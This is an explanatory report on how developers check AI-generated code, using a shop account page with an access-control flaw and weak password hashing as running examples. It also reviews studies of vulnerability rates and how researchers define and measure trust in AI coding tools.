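# How developers' trust in AI coding tools and awareness of their risks affect how closely they check the code

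## How AI-written code is produced and where people check it

AI coding tools use large language models, trained on large amounts of text and source code, to write software from instructions in ordinary language. Since 2021, when GitHub first showed Copilot, these tools have gone from completing a programmer's line to building whole applications, and professional developers now use them for much of their work. The code usually does what the developer asked for, but it often contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read other people's data or take over their accounts. Companies expect their developers to catch those flaws before release. Researchers have therefore begun to study how closely developers check the code, and whether trust in the tool or awareness of its risks affects this.

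AI coding tools come in two forms. A *coding assistant* suggests or writes code, which a developer accepts, edits or rejects. A *coding agent* also acts by itself, for example by running commands or changing files. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large border and justice databases, traces these tools back some thirty years to IntelliSense, a Microsoft feature that completed the names of commands. Completion based on a large model arrived in 2020, followed by chat windows and then tools that could process a whole repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. The agency's main example of an agent is Claude Code, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Checking the two kinds of tool differs mainly in pace, because a developer sees an assistant's work piece by piece, while an agent may change a dozen files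 before anyone looks.

### From the request to the generated code

Suppose an online shop wants an account page where customers can change their name, email address and password. A developer gives a coding tool a prompt, which is a description of the page in a sentence or two.

A developer can prevent flaws before any code exists by stating security requirements in the prompt, such as that customers may edit only their own profile and that the shop must store passwords in a form a thief cannot use. Prompts often omit such requirements. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that the agent then makes these decisions implicitly, and that users who test only whether the feature works do not examine them.

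The next opportunity comes while the tool is writing. With an assistant, the developer can reject each suggestion as it appears in the editor. An agent works through a longer series of steps and, depending on its settings, may pause for the developer's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This step is called action approval.

### Two flaws the account page could have

When a customer saves the page, the browser sends the new name and email address to an *endpoint*, an address on the shop's server that handles one kind of request. The browser also sends a user ID so that the server can find the right record. An insecure endpoint updates whichever record the ID points to. This works as intended when customer 4117's browser sends 4117. But customers control what their own browsers send, and customer 4117 can use tools built into any browser to change the number to 4118. The endpoint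 then replaces another customer's email address with the attacker's. The attacker requests a password reset, receives the link, and takes over the account. To prevent this, the server must compare the ID in the request with the ID of the logged-in user and refuse the request if they differ.

The crudest way to store passwords is in plain text, where anyone who copies the database has them all. *Hashing* is better. A hash function turns a password into a string of fixed length, always the same string for the same password, and nobody has a practical way to reverse the calculation. At login, the server hashes what the customer typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the hashes can still hash likely passwords and look for matches, or look the hashes up in a table computed in advance. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used such an attack on code from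 a Llama model that stored passwords with SHA-256, a respected general-purpose hash function. They recovered a password of six lowercase letters in 0.01 milliseconds.

A *salt* defeats the ready-made table. It is a random value, different for every customer, that the server mixes into the password before hashing and stores beside the result. Two customers with the same password then have different hashes, so the thief has to attack each account separately. Salting doesn't slow the attack on any one account, though; that depends on the hash function. MD5, which dates from the early 1990s, is fast by design, and one modern graphics card can compute tens of billions of MD5 hashes a second. At twenty billion a second, a thief can try all 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters in about ten seconds. MD5 also lets people construct two files with the same hash, but the problem for passwords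 is its speed, which SHA-256 shares. The functions bcrypt and Argon2 are deliberately slow. The developer sets how much work each hash takes and, with Argon2, how much memory it uses. If those settings hold the thief to a thousand guesses a second, the same search takes more than six years, while a customer logging in waits a fraction of a second.

### Reading, testing and reviewing the code

When developers read the generated code, they usually read a *diff*, a listing of the lines that a change adds and removes, with a little of the surrounding code for context. A call to MD5 appears on an added line, where a developer who knows about password storage will notice it. The endpoint's flaw is a missing line, so the reader has to think of what should be there even though all the visible code is correct. Some developers don't read the code and judge the software by using it, a practice called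 *vibe coding*.

Testing comes next. A *functional test* runs the program and checks whether it does what the developer wanted. For the profile endpoint, a natural test logs in as customer 4117, sends a new name, and confirms that record 4117 has changed, and the flawed endpoint passes. For passwords, the test registers a customer and checks that the right password works and a wrong one fails. The code passes whether it stores passwords in plain text or hashes them with MD5 or Argon2. To write a *security test*, someone first has to think of what an attacker might do, such as logging in as customer 4117 and trying to change record 4118.

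Agents often write tests too, and a long list of passed tests can make their work look thorough. Wu and colleagues describe an attempt by the model Kimi-K3 to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports user-uploaded files. The agent read eleven files for context, wrote its own tests, found and fixed a fault in the handling of corrupt archives, and expanded its tests from 27 checks to 33. The code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it processed uploaded data with a setting that lets the data create program objects. On the same task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting.

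Security tests alone would not be enough either, because code can be safe and still not work. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, had the model Qwen3-Coder-30B write a function that puts user-supplied values into the header of a web response. In all five attempts it left out a check for line breaks, so an attacker could have added their own header lines. When the researchers supplied descriptions of known weaknesses with the task, the model added the check, but in four out of five attempts its code also rejected ordinary language settings.

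After the tests pass, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the project's main code. It includes the diff, a description and the results of automatic checks. These checks often include *static analysis*, in which a program examines the code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns. Someone still has to read the warnings and decide what to do about them. Static analysis can easily find the MD5 flaw by the function's name, but a general-purpose scanner is poorly suited to finding the flaw in the endpoint because it has no record of the shop's rule about who may edit which profile.

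How much these scanners miss is disputed. Blain and Noiseux ran two common ones, Semgrep and Bandit, on 250 AI-written programs and got warnings on 19 (7.6%), while their own detector flagged 162. A third scanner, CodeQL, found nothing in 90 programs that they had mathematically proved to contain a flaw. However, Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the detector, and many of their proofs show that a calculation in memory allocation overflows for some very large input, not that an attacker could supply it. The comparison still gives good reason not to assume a program is free of flaws because a scanner finds none.

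The last scheduled check by a person is *code review*. A colleague reads the diff in the pull request, comments, and either asks for changes or approves it. It helps that reviewers come to the code fresh, but they know less than the developer about the purpose of the change, and they now have more to read. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms using records of their software work. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, a larger share of changes needed revision, and review became the bottleneck that kept faster coding from producing more finished software. Reviewers were evidently still finding things to object to, but the number of comments doesn't show how many were about serious problems, such as a missing access check, and how many were about minor ones, such as naming.

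After approval, the change goes into the main code and eventually reaches customers. Some companies do a security audit before release. Without one, an attacker may be the next person to examine the profile endpoint.

### How much code AI writes, and how often it is flawed

Figures for the volume of AI-written code come mostly from companies and developers themselves. In April 2026, Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they reported that about 47% of their previous month's code was written entirely by agents and about 27% with no AI.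 JetBrains sells coding tools, and its figures are rough because respondents chose ranges, which makes the categories add up to more than 100%.

*Classifiers*, programs trained to tell human from AI code, can estimate AI use without relying on anyone's memory. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites one such estimate, that AI was generating 29 to 30% of the Python functions written by US contributors by the end of 2024. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which also used a classifier, found that AI-generated code made up 41% of the code from the newest users of the code-sharing site GitHub and 28% from the most experienced. By the time of the 2026 JetBrains survey, senior developers were more likely to leave nearly all the writing to agents. If that holds, the people best able to spot flaws are also handing over much of the code.

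Measurements of how often AI-written code is flawed differ widely, mostly because the studies use different tasks. Wu and colleagues based their tasks on 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the affected code, described what it should do without mentioning security, and had six agents rewrite it as a function, as a file and as a larger part of the project. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of tasks. This suggests that current agents seldom avoid a vulnerability that nobody has pointed out. It doesn't mean that three quarters of everyday AI code is vulnerable, because every task was built around a known vulnerability and the researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases. The agents did best on memory errors, which can be prevented by careful coding in the immediate area, with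 34.3% of attempts both working and secure. The figure for access control, which includes the profile endpoint, was 18.3%.

Results are better on shorter, easier tasks. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 119 small programming tasks, a hundred times each. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that worked but failed the security test ran from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share had fallen by more than 17 percentage points since GPT-4o in 2024. Google's had hardly changed, because its models had improved at writing working code about as fast as they had improved at writing secure code. An upgrade can also bring back an old weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing programs that execute text supplied by an attacker, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them again.

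Other studies rely on detectors and share their limits. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) used two scanners to check first drafts for 26 security-sensitive Python tasks. The scanners found nothing wrong in 54.4% of the drafts from Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.6% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Blain and Noiseux reported flaws in 44% of the password and login programs written by seven models, most of them older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Much lower figures come from code that people had chosen to publish. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned 7,703 files whose comments credited an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT, and CodeQL flagged about 12%. They collected the files in February 2024, and many would have contained little security-related code. The most quoted figure, that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs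 were vulnerable, is from 2022 and is now out of date.

The estimates don't give a single rate, but on any of them, code that works and passes its tests is vulnerable often enough to be worth a second look. In most teams, a person does that check. Many developers know the risk, but looking for the condition missing from the profile endpoint takes time and attention, and by then the tests have passed and the next task is waiting, so knowing the risk may not make them check more closely.

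## What trust in a coding tool means

Trust could explain why some developers check AI-written code less closely than others. To test that, researchers have to measure trust separately from checking. A widely used definition comes from research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. A developer who asks a coding assistant for the shop's account page and expects the result to be safe trusts the assistant in this sense.

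*Distrust* is the expectation that the tool will get things wrong or do damage, which is more than a lack of trust. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, placed "a neutral space" between trust and distrust. A developer opening a tool for the first time may well neither trust nor distrust it. Some questionnaire evidence also suggests that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

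*Reliance* is the behaviour of using the tool's output, whatever the developer thinks of it. It becomes *overreliance* when a developer accepts output that they should have rejected or corrected. *Scrutiny* is the checking, such as reading, testing or looking for flaws, that a developer does before accepting code or letting an agent act.

### Two developers whose behaviour misleads

A developer can rely on a coding assistant without trusting it. Suppose she thinks it is bad at access control, but the account page is due soon, so she pastes in its code for the profile endpoint without reading it. Someone who saw only the project's history would think she trusted the tool. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes the same mismatch between trust and behavior among colleagues. An employee may act as if he trusts a co-worker because a powerful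 manager would punish any misconduct, or because he has no alternative.

A developer may trust a coding assistant but still read every line of its code before merging because his company requires it. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" them, which allows for trust alongside checking. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a person who monitors someone has, to that extent, stopped trusting them. But this developer reads the code because of the rule and would happily skip the reading.

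His trust may still affect how he reads. He could follow the rule by reading every line of the profile endpoint, find each one correct, and never notice that a check is missing. Time spent on a diff, or the number of lines opened, is therefore a weak measure of scrutiny unless researchers also know what the person was looking for.

### What the research on automation adds

Lee and See explain such mismatches with a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so whether trust leads to reliance also depends on factors such as workload, perceived risk, lack of time and the effort of using the machine. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators with high confidence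 in themselves and low trust in an automatic controller tended to work by hand, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the controller. By the same logic, a developer who has never written code to store passwords safely might accept the assistant's version even without much trust in the assistant.

Reliance also affects trust. People usually have to use automation to learn how dependable it is, but once they trust it highly, they may monitor it less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. This loop is more worrying for vulnerabilities than for ordinary bugs. The flawed endpoint works for every honest customer, so each successful use looks like evidence that the assistant wrote it correctly.

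Parasuraman and Riley had named the resulting errors in 1997. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, with no implication of malice. *Disuse* means neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. A developer who merges the flawed endpoint is misusing the assistant, while discarding a sound password function to write a worse one by hand is disuse.

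Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, which is a concern for security scanners that flag a lot of harmless code. They used the word *abuse* for cases where designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever work the machine doesn't do. A company that has agents write most of its code and gives one reviewer the job of approving all of it would fit this description.

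People also need some basis for their trust. Mayer and colleagues, writing about people at work, named three: *ability*, or competence in a particular field; *benevolence*, or goodwill towards the person doing the trusting; and *integrity*, or adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Lee and See's rough equivalents for machines are *performance* (what the automation does), *purpose* (why its designers built it) and *process* (how it works). Mayer and colleagues added that people differ in their general propensity to trust.

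Ability, as a component of trust, carries over easily to coding tools, but researchers have had to improvise definitions for the other components. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) connects integrity with how vendors select training data and add guardrails. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) connects it with the architecture of the language model behind GitHub Copilot. A developer could easily approve of the vendor's choices and know nothing about the model's architecture, so two studies that both report on "integrity" may not be comparable.

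Mayer and colleagues stress that ability is specific to a domain. A firm might trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Similarly, a developer who has watched a tool produce working features for months has learned a lot about its ability to write working code, but may have learned very little about its ability to write secure code.

### Calibrated trust

Whether more trust is good depends on how capable the tool is. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities *calibration*. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which encourages misuse. They call trust that falls short "distrust", but *undertrust* is clearer, because a developer who distrusts a poor tool is judging it correctly.

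They also describe trust by its *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts the best current model about as much as a small one from 2023 has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests did better on memory errors than on access control, so a developer with high functional specificity would trust them less with the profile endpoint. A developer with high temporal specificity would reassess their trust after an upgrade, since a new model can bring back an old weakness.

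People can make this kind of distinction. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those operators could see the fault, whereas a developer may not learn which of a tool's earlier suggestions were vulnerable until an attacker finds the vulnerabilities.

*Calibrated trust*, in the full sense, rises and falls with how dependable the tool is on the task at hand. An acceptance rate, the share of suggestions a developer accepts, cannot measure it. For example, an assistant offers 100 suggestions, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a vulnerability. Anna and Paul each review all 100 and accept the ones they expect to be sound.

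| | Sound, accepted | Flawed, accepted | Sound, rejected | Flawed, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Paul | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Anna and Paul both accepted 80% of the suggestions. Anna accepted 97.5% of the sound suggestions and 10% of the flawed ones. Paul accepted 80% of each, as he could expect if he had chosen at random. Anna made 4 wrong decisions and Paul made 32.

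Paul correctly expects the tool to be right 80% of the time, but he can't tell when it is right, so he overrelies on 16 flawed suggestions and rejects 16 good ones. Advising him to trust the tool less would do little good. If he accepted only 40 suggestions, just as indiscriminately, he would still let in about 8 vulnerabilities and would reject about 48 good suggestions. He needs a way to tell good suggestions from flawed ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, similarly distinguishes trust, as a broad impression of a system, from reliance, which involves telling one case from another. It warns that more trust does not necessarily improve reliance.

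The table is hard to fill in with real data, because a vendor's logs record which suggestions a developer accepted but not which ones were sound. Even complete counts would measure reliance, and we can infer trust from them only if we assume that Anna and Paul accept the suggestions they expect to be sound. Without that assumption, Anna might be a thorough sceptic who tests everything. The counts also treat all vulnerabilities alike, although either of the two Anna let through could be the one in the profile endpoint.

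### How software researchers have used the word

Researchers like acceptance rates because they are easy to collect, since coding tools can record every suggestion a developer takes, changes or refuses. Baltes and colleagues wrote their review partly in response to studies of trust that were co-authored by people at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in wider use of the tools. Some of those studies measured trust as adoption of the tool or as a high acceptance rate.

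To compare software engineering with neighbouring fields, the reviewers searched Google Scholar for work on trust in software engineering, human-computer interaction and information systems, with and without AI, and took the top 50 results from each of the six searches. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, 13 software engineering research papers remained, one of which cited Mayer and colleagues' definition. In information systems, 20 of the 24 papers they analysed built on an existing model of trust, as did about half of those in human-computer interaction.

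Thirteen papers are not many, so the researchers also gathered all 2,670 full research papers that three leading software engineering conferences and two journals published from 2022 to 2024. The word "trust" appeared in the title or abstract of 58. Three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model, Lee and See's.

That is a strikingly low number, although some of the 58 mentioned trust only in passing and perhaps had little need to define it. The sample also leaves out security conferences, where researchers publish much of the work on AI and vulnerabilities. The reviewers did not count how many papers treat acceptance as trust. They give only examples, so the practice clearly exists, but its frequency is uncertain.

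The reviewers argue that acceptance is a poor measure of trust because it is a behaviour, which a deadline or the nature of the task can change while trust stays the same. An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the trust behind it is justified. Still, they say acceptance can serve as a rough proxy when researchers compare two ways of presenting the same suggestions. In one study they cite, a dashboard that showed developers their own Copilot acceptance rate helped them form more realistic expectations. Shah and colleagues, who surveyed 71 students using Copilot, decided against acceptance rates because they wanted to measure an attitude, and because programmers often preferred to get code through Copilot's chat window, where acceptance is harder to count than in the editor. It is even harder to count when an agent rewrites a dozen files at once.

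Baltes and colleagues recommend that software researchers read the older literature, adopt one of its models and its vocabulary, and state which aspect of trust they are measuring and with which tested questionnaire. They also want researchers to account for participants' general readiness to trust and their opinion of the vendor, because trust in a company can carry over to its products. Finally, they recommend describing what was at stake, because people with nothing to lose in an experiment may behave quite differently when working on safety-critical software.

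The developer with the five o'clock deadline may distrust the assistant and still feel comfortable because she trusts the tests and the colleague who will review her pull request. Baltes and colleagues call it "trust laundering" when weak trust in the AI's output turns into stronger trust in the process around it. This can be reasonable, since the process exists to catch mistakes. But trust in a process can also be badly calibrated, and functional tests would not catch the flaw in the profile endpoint. A questionnaire that asks only about the assistant would record her distrust of it but not the trust in the process that explains what she did.

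### The objection that people can only rely on tools

Many philosophers would say that neither Anna nor Paul trusts the assistant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting people means being vulnerable to betrayal by them and counting on them to be competent and willing. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) discusses a 1986 essay by Annette Baier, who argued that goodwill distinguishes trust from reliance. People can rely on someone's dependable habits, or even on their fear, but they trust someone when they count on that person's goodwill towards them. Code that stores passwords in plain text can seriously harm a shop's customers even though no ill will is involved.

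Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this argument to AI in detail. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but in Ryan's view they are relying on it rather than trusting it, because it cannot betray them and lacks the kind of motive that trust requires. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. That could easily happen in software, where a team writing an incident report might blame "the AI" for a vulnerability that a developer accepted and a reviewer approved.

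Lee and See concede part of this. They write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that users often attribute motives to it. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people can trust things that aren't agents. A climber trusts a rope, which has no goodwill toward her, when she stops wondering whether it will hold. In a 2021 essay for the New Statesman, Nguyen wrote that by trusting "we lower the barrier of monitoring, challenging and checking", which is a fair description of vibe coding. But this definition makes reduced checking part of trust, so researchers who use it can't investigate whether trust leads developers to check less. Lee and See's definition leaves that question open.

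*Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023) raises a different problem for the objectors. If people cannot trust machines, it becomes hard to say that they distrust them. Yet "I don't trust it with access control" is clear, and useful for a colleague to hear. Coding agents may further blur the line between trust and reliance. Jones insisted that people merely rely on machinery, but she allowed that they could trust agents "natural or artificial", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records.

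In studies of developers, this dispute is largely about wording. A reader who agrees with Ryan can replace "trusts the tool" with "expects the tool to be dependable" without changing the findings about checking. The wording matters more for questions about benevolence, because developers who rate an assistant's good intentions may be rating its politeness or the company that sells it. Ryan's point about responsibility holds with either wording. If an attacker exploits the profile endpoint, the people who built, accepted and approved it are responsible.

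## Measuring trust with questionnaires and interviews

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly have to ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The resulting scores are less exact than they look, because a developer who gives Copilot 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness may be thinking of its working features, its access checks, or Microsoft.

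### How researchers build and test a scale

A *scale* is a set of statements, called *items*, about the same attitude. Respondents rate each item, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. Averaging partly cancels out reactions to the wording of individual items. For example, a developer may disagree with "The system has integrity" because they think software can't have integrity, but still agree that the system is reliable. Some items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers who want one overall score reverse the ratings of these items before averaging, so that a 2 out of 7 becomes a 6.

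Researchers use *factor analysis* to check whether the items measure the same attitude, starting from the correlations between items. If a single attitude, or factor, drives all the answers, each item has a *loading*, which is close to 1 if answers to it follow the attitude closely and close to 0 if they hardly do. Any two items should then correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. With twelve items, a one-factor model has to reproduce 66 correlations from twelve loadings. If the positive items correlate more strongly with each other, and more weakly with the negative items, than the model predicts, researchers need a second factor.

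Exploratory factor analysis looks for the number of factors and the items that belong to each. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a model in which researchers have specified the grouping in advance. They judge how well the model fits with several indices. RMSEA and SRMR measure how far the model's predictions are from the data, and CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. By common rules of thumb, RMSEA should be below 0.06, SRMR no higher than 0.08, and CFI at least 0.95.

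*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form depends on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an average correlation of 0.6 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.82 and twelve give 0.95. Researchers generally want at least 0.7. But a high alpha does not prove that the items measure one thing. Twelve items that fall into groups of seven and five, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.5 between the groups, also give an alpha of 0.95.

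A scale also needs *validity*, meaning that it measures trust and not something else. Scores should rise when people watch a system do well, correlate with related attitudes, and predict an outcome. In most validation studies, that outcome is what people say they intend to do.

### The Jian questionnaire, and whether distrust is the opposite of trust

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most predates AI coding tools. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to base it on what people mean by trust, whereas earlier questionnaires had started from a theory. They collected words from those questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, then added and removed words using the judgments of seven graduate students in linguistics or English. Another 120 students rated how closely each of the remaining 96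 words related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people judged the similarity of all 435 pairs that could be made from 30 of the words. The researchers grouped the words by these judgments and wrote seven positive and five negative statements to match the groups.

The more strongly a word was linked to trust, the more negatively it was linked to distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 for trust in machines. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. But this correlation is across words, with each word's ratings averaged over about twenty people. It shows that "reliability" and "deception" are opposites in the language, but it doesn't show whether one person can both trust and distrust the same machine. Nobody in the three experiments rated a machine they had used. Expert reviewers for a database of human-robot interaction scales also found it unclear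 whether anyone had tested the finished statements or only the words behind them.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues ran the missing test with AI. They recruited 1,500 US residents online and kept 1,485. Each person watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the questionnaire after each, with the word "AI" in place of "system". Each person saw one system behave well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

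The one-factor model met none of the fit thresholds (RMSEA 0.157, SRMR 0.085, CFI 0.887). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit much better (SRMR 0.051, CFI 0.952), although its RMSEA of 0.103 was still poor. Both the trust items (alpha 0.94) and the distrust items (alpha 0.88) had good reliability. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Trust was associated with positive feelings (0.41), but distrust had only a weak negative association with them (−0.17).

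Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately. A combined score can hide the difference between a developer who has used a coding assistant for a year, trusting it with page layouts but not with access control, and a newcomer who has no opinion. The experienced developer might average 6 on both sets of items, and the newcomer might average 2 on both. Flipping the distrust items and averaging all twelve gives overall scores of 4.3 and 3.7, both near the middle, although only the experienced developer knows what she wants to check.

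A serious objection to the two-factor result is that the wording of the items could have produced it. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive ones, and people sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which can be enough to produce two factors. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate the two attitudes. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but could not rule out the wording as the cause. They still treat the twelve items as one measure, partly because its alpha was about 0.94. That is weak support, since two distinct groups of items can easily produce an alpha that high. It is sensible to report both scores, which takes no extra effort, without taking a position on whether trust and distrust are separate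 attitudes.

The questionnaire suits some machines better than others. Respondents rate whether the system "provides security", by which Jian and colleagues meant something close to reassurance, but a developer rating a coding assistant could easily take it to be about vulnerabilities. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording to fit their subject, usually without testing the new version. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026) takes its items from another older scale, by Madsen and Gregor, and replaces "the system" with "Copilot". One item is that Copilot responds the same way under the same conditions. Language models often vary their answers to an identical prompt, so a student may disagree because they know this, not because they distrust Copilot.

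### Scales for AI tools and for developers

The Trust in Explainable AI (TXAI) scale is a newer alternative. Hoffman and colleagues designed it for systems that explain their output, drawing on the Jian questionnaire and other existing scales. In *What Guides Our Choices?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2024) describe it as validated, but Scharowski and colleagues write that no validated questionnaire designed for AI exists. Choudhuri and colleagues used four of its items, to avoid tiring respondents, and got an alpha of 0.86 from 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft in February and March 2024.

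Choudhuri and colleagues used the same survey to turn PICSE into a questionnaire. PICSE is a list of things that software engineers told Johnson and colleagues in interviews affect their trust in a tool. It is named for its five groups: personal, interaction, control, system and expectations. Choudhuri and colleagues wrote 17 items from the list and tested whether developers' answers fell into those groups, but the answers did not fit (RMSEA 0.104, CFI 0.925). After an exploratory analysis suggested a different arrangement, the researchers dropped seven items and settled on four factors: the quality of the system and its output, practical value, ease of use, and how well the tool keeps to the developer's goals. The new version fitted well (RMSEA 0.048, CFI 0.982), but they checked it on the same responses that had suggested it, so a fresh sample would be a stronger test.

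PICSE's one item on safe and secure practices belongs to the quality factor, along with accuracy, performance, matching the developer's style and a polished presentation. A developer who loves the tool's clean output but worries about its access control would get a middling or good score on quality, because averaging the items would hide her worry. The seven items dropped for statistical reasons included the support a tool gives for validating its output and the developer's control over how to use that output, both of which could still matter for checking. PICSE measures possible reasons for trust, so researchers still need something like TXAI to measure the trust itself.

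*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes *perceived trust*, which questionnaires measure, from *demonstrated trust*, which people show through their behavior. Demonstrated trust is reliance, and none of these instruments measures it, even the well-tested ones.

### Short scales and single questions

The twelve-item Jian questionnaire is too long to give every few minutes while someone is coding. McGrath and colleagues cut it to three items, on whether the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two studies, a total of 362 people read descriptions of an assistant that performed well or badly, or behaved fairly or unfairly. Scores on the short form differed between these descriptions, as scores on the long form did. Short-form scores also predicted whether people intended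 to follow the assistant's advice. But participants reported their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other, and they had only read about the assistant. The researchers call for studies of actual behaviour.

Their results also refine Baltes and colleagues' advice that researchers account for people's general readiness to trust. Readiness to trust machines was mostly associated with higher trust in the AI systems, but readiness to trust other people mostly was not. A researcher who measures only readiness to trust people could therefore conclude that personality has no effect.

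The alpha of the three-item form was 0.97, which implies an average correlation between items above 0.9. Respondents were treating the items as nearly the same question, so one item might be enough. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared trust measures in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found that a single question was as sensitive to changes in trust as two validated questionnaires. Large industry surveys rely on single questions, such as whether developers trust the accuracy of AI output. These questions are quick, thousands of people will answer them, and they can show a trend if the wording stays the same from year to year.

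Single questions are much worse at showing what the trust is about. The flawed profile endpoint does exactly what the developer asked for, so he could truthfully say that he trusts the accuracy of the tool's output without ever having considered its security. Researchers also can't check a single item for internal consistency. When space is limited, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests a minimum of two questions, on whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. This at least separates trust from intended reliance, and a third question could name a task such as access control.

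### Following the same people over time

To find out how trust changes with use, researchers have to measure the same people's trust repeatedly. Shah and colleagues did this in 2025 with 71 students in an advanced software engineering course in San Diego, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students filled in a six-item survey at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture. During the lecture, they heard how language models produce text, watched the instructor demonstrate Copilot, including some of its mistakes, and tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to add a feature to a code editor of about 23,500 lines using Copilot, and filled in the survey a third time afterward. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

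| Item, shortened | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14* |
| I understand it well enough to know what it will do | 2.59 | 3.58* | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89* | 2.99 |
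| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

*Statistically significant change since the previous survey.

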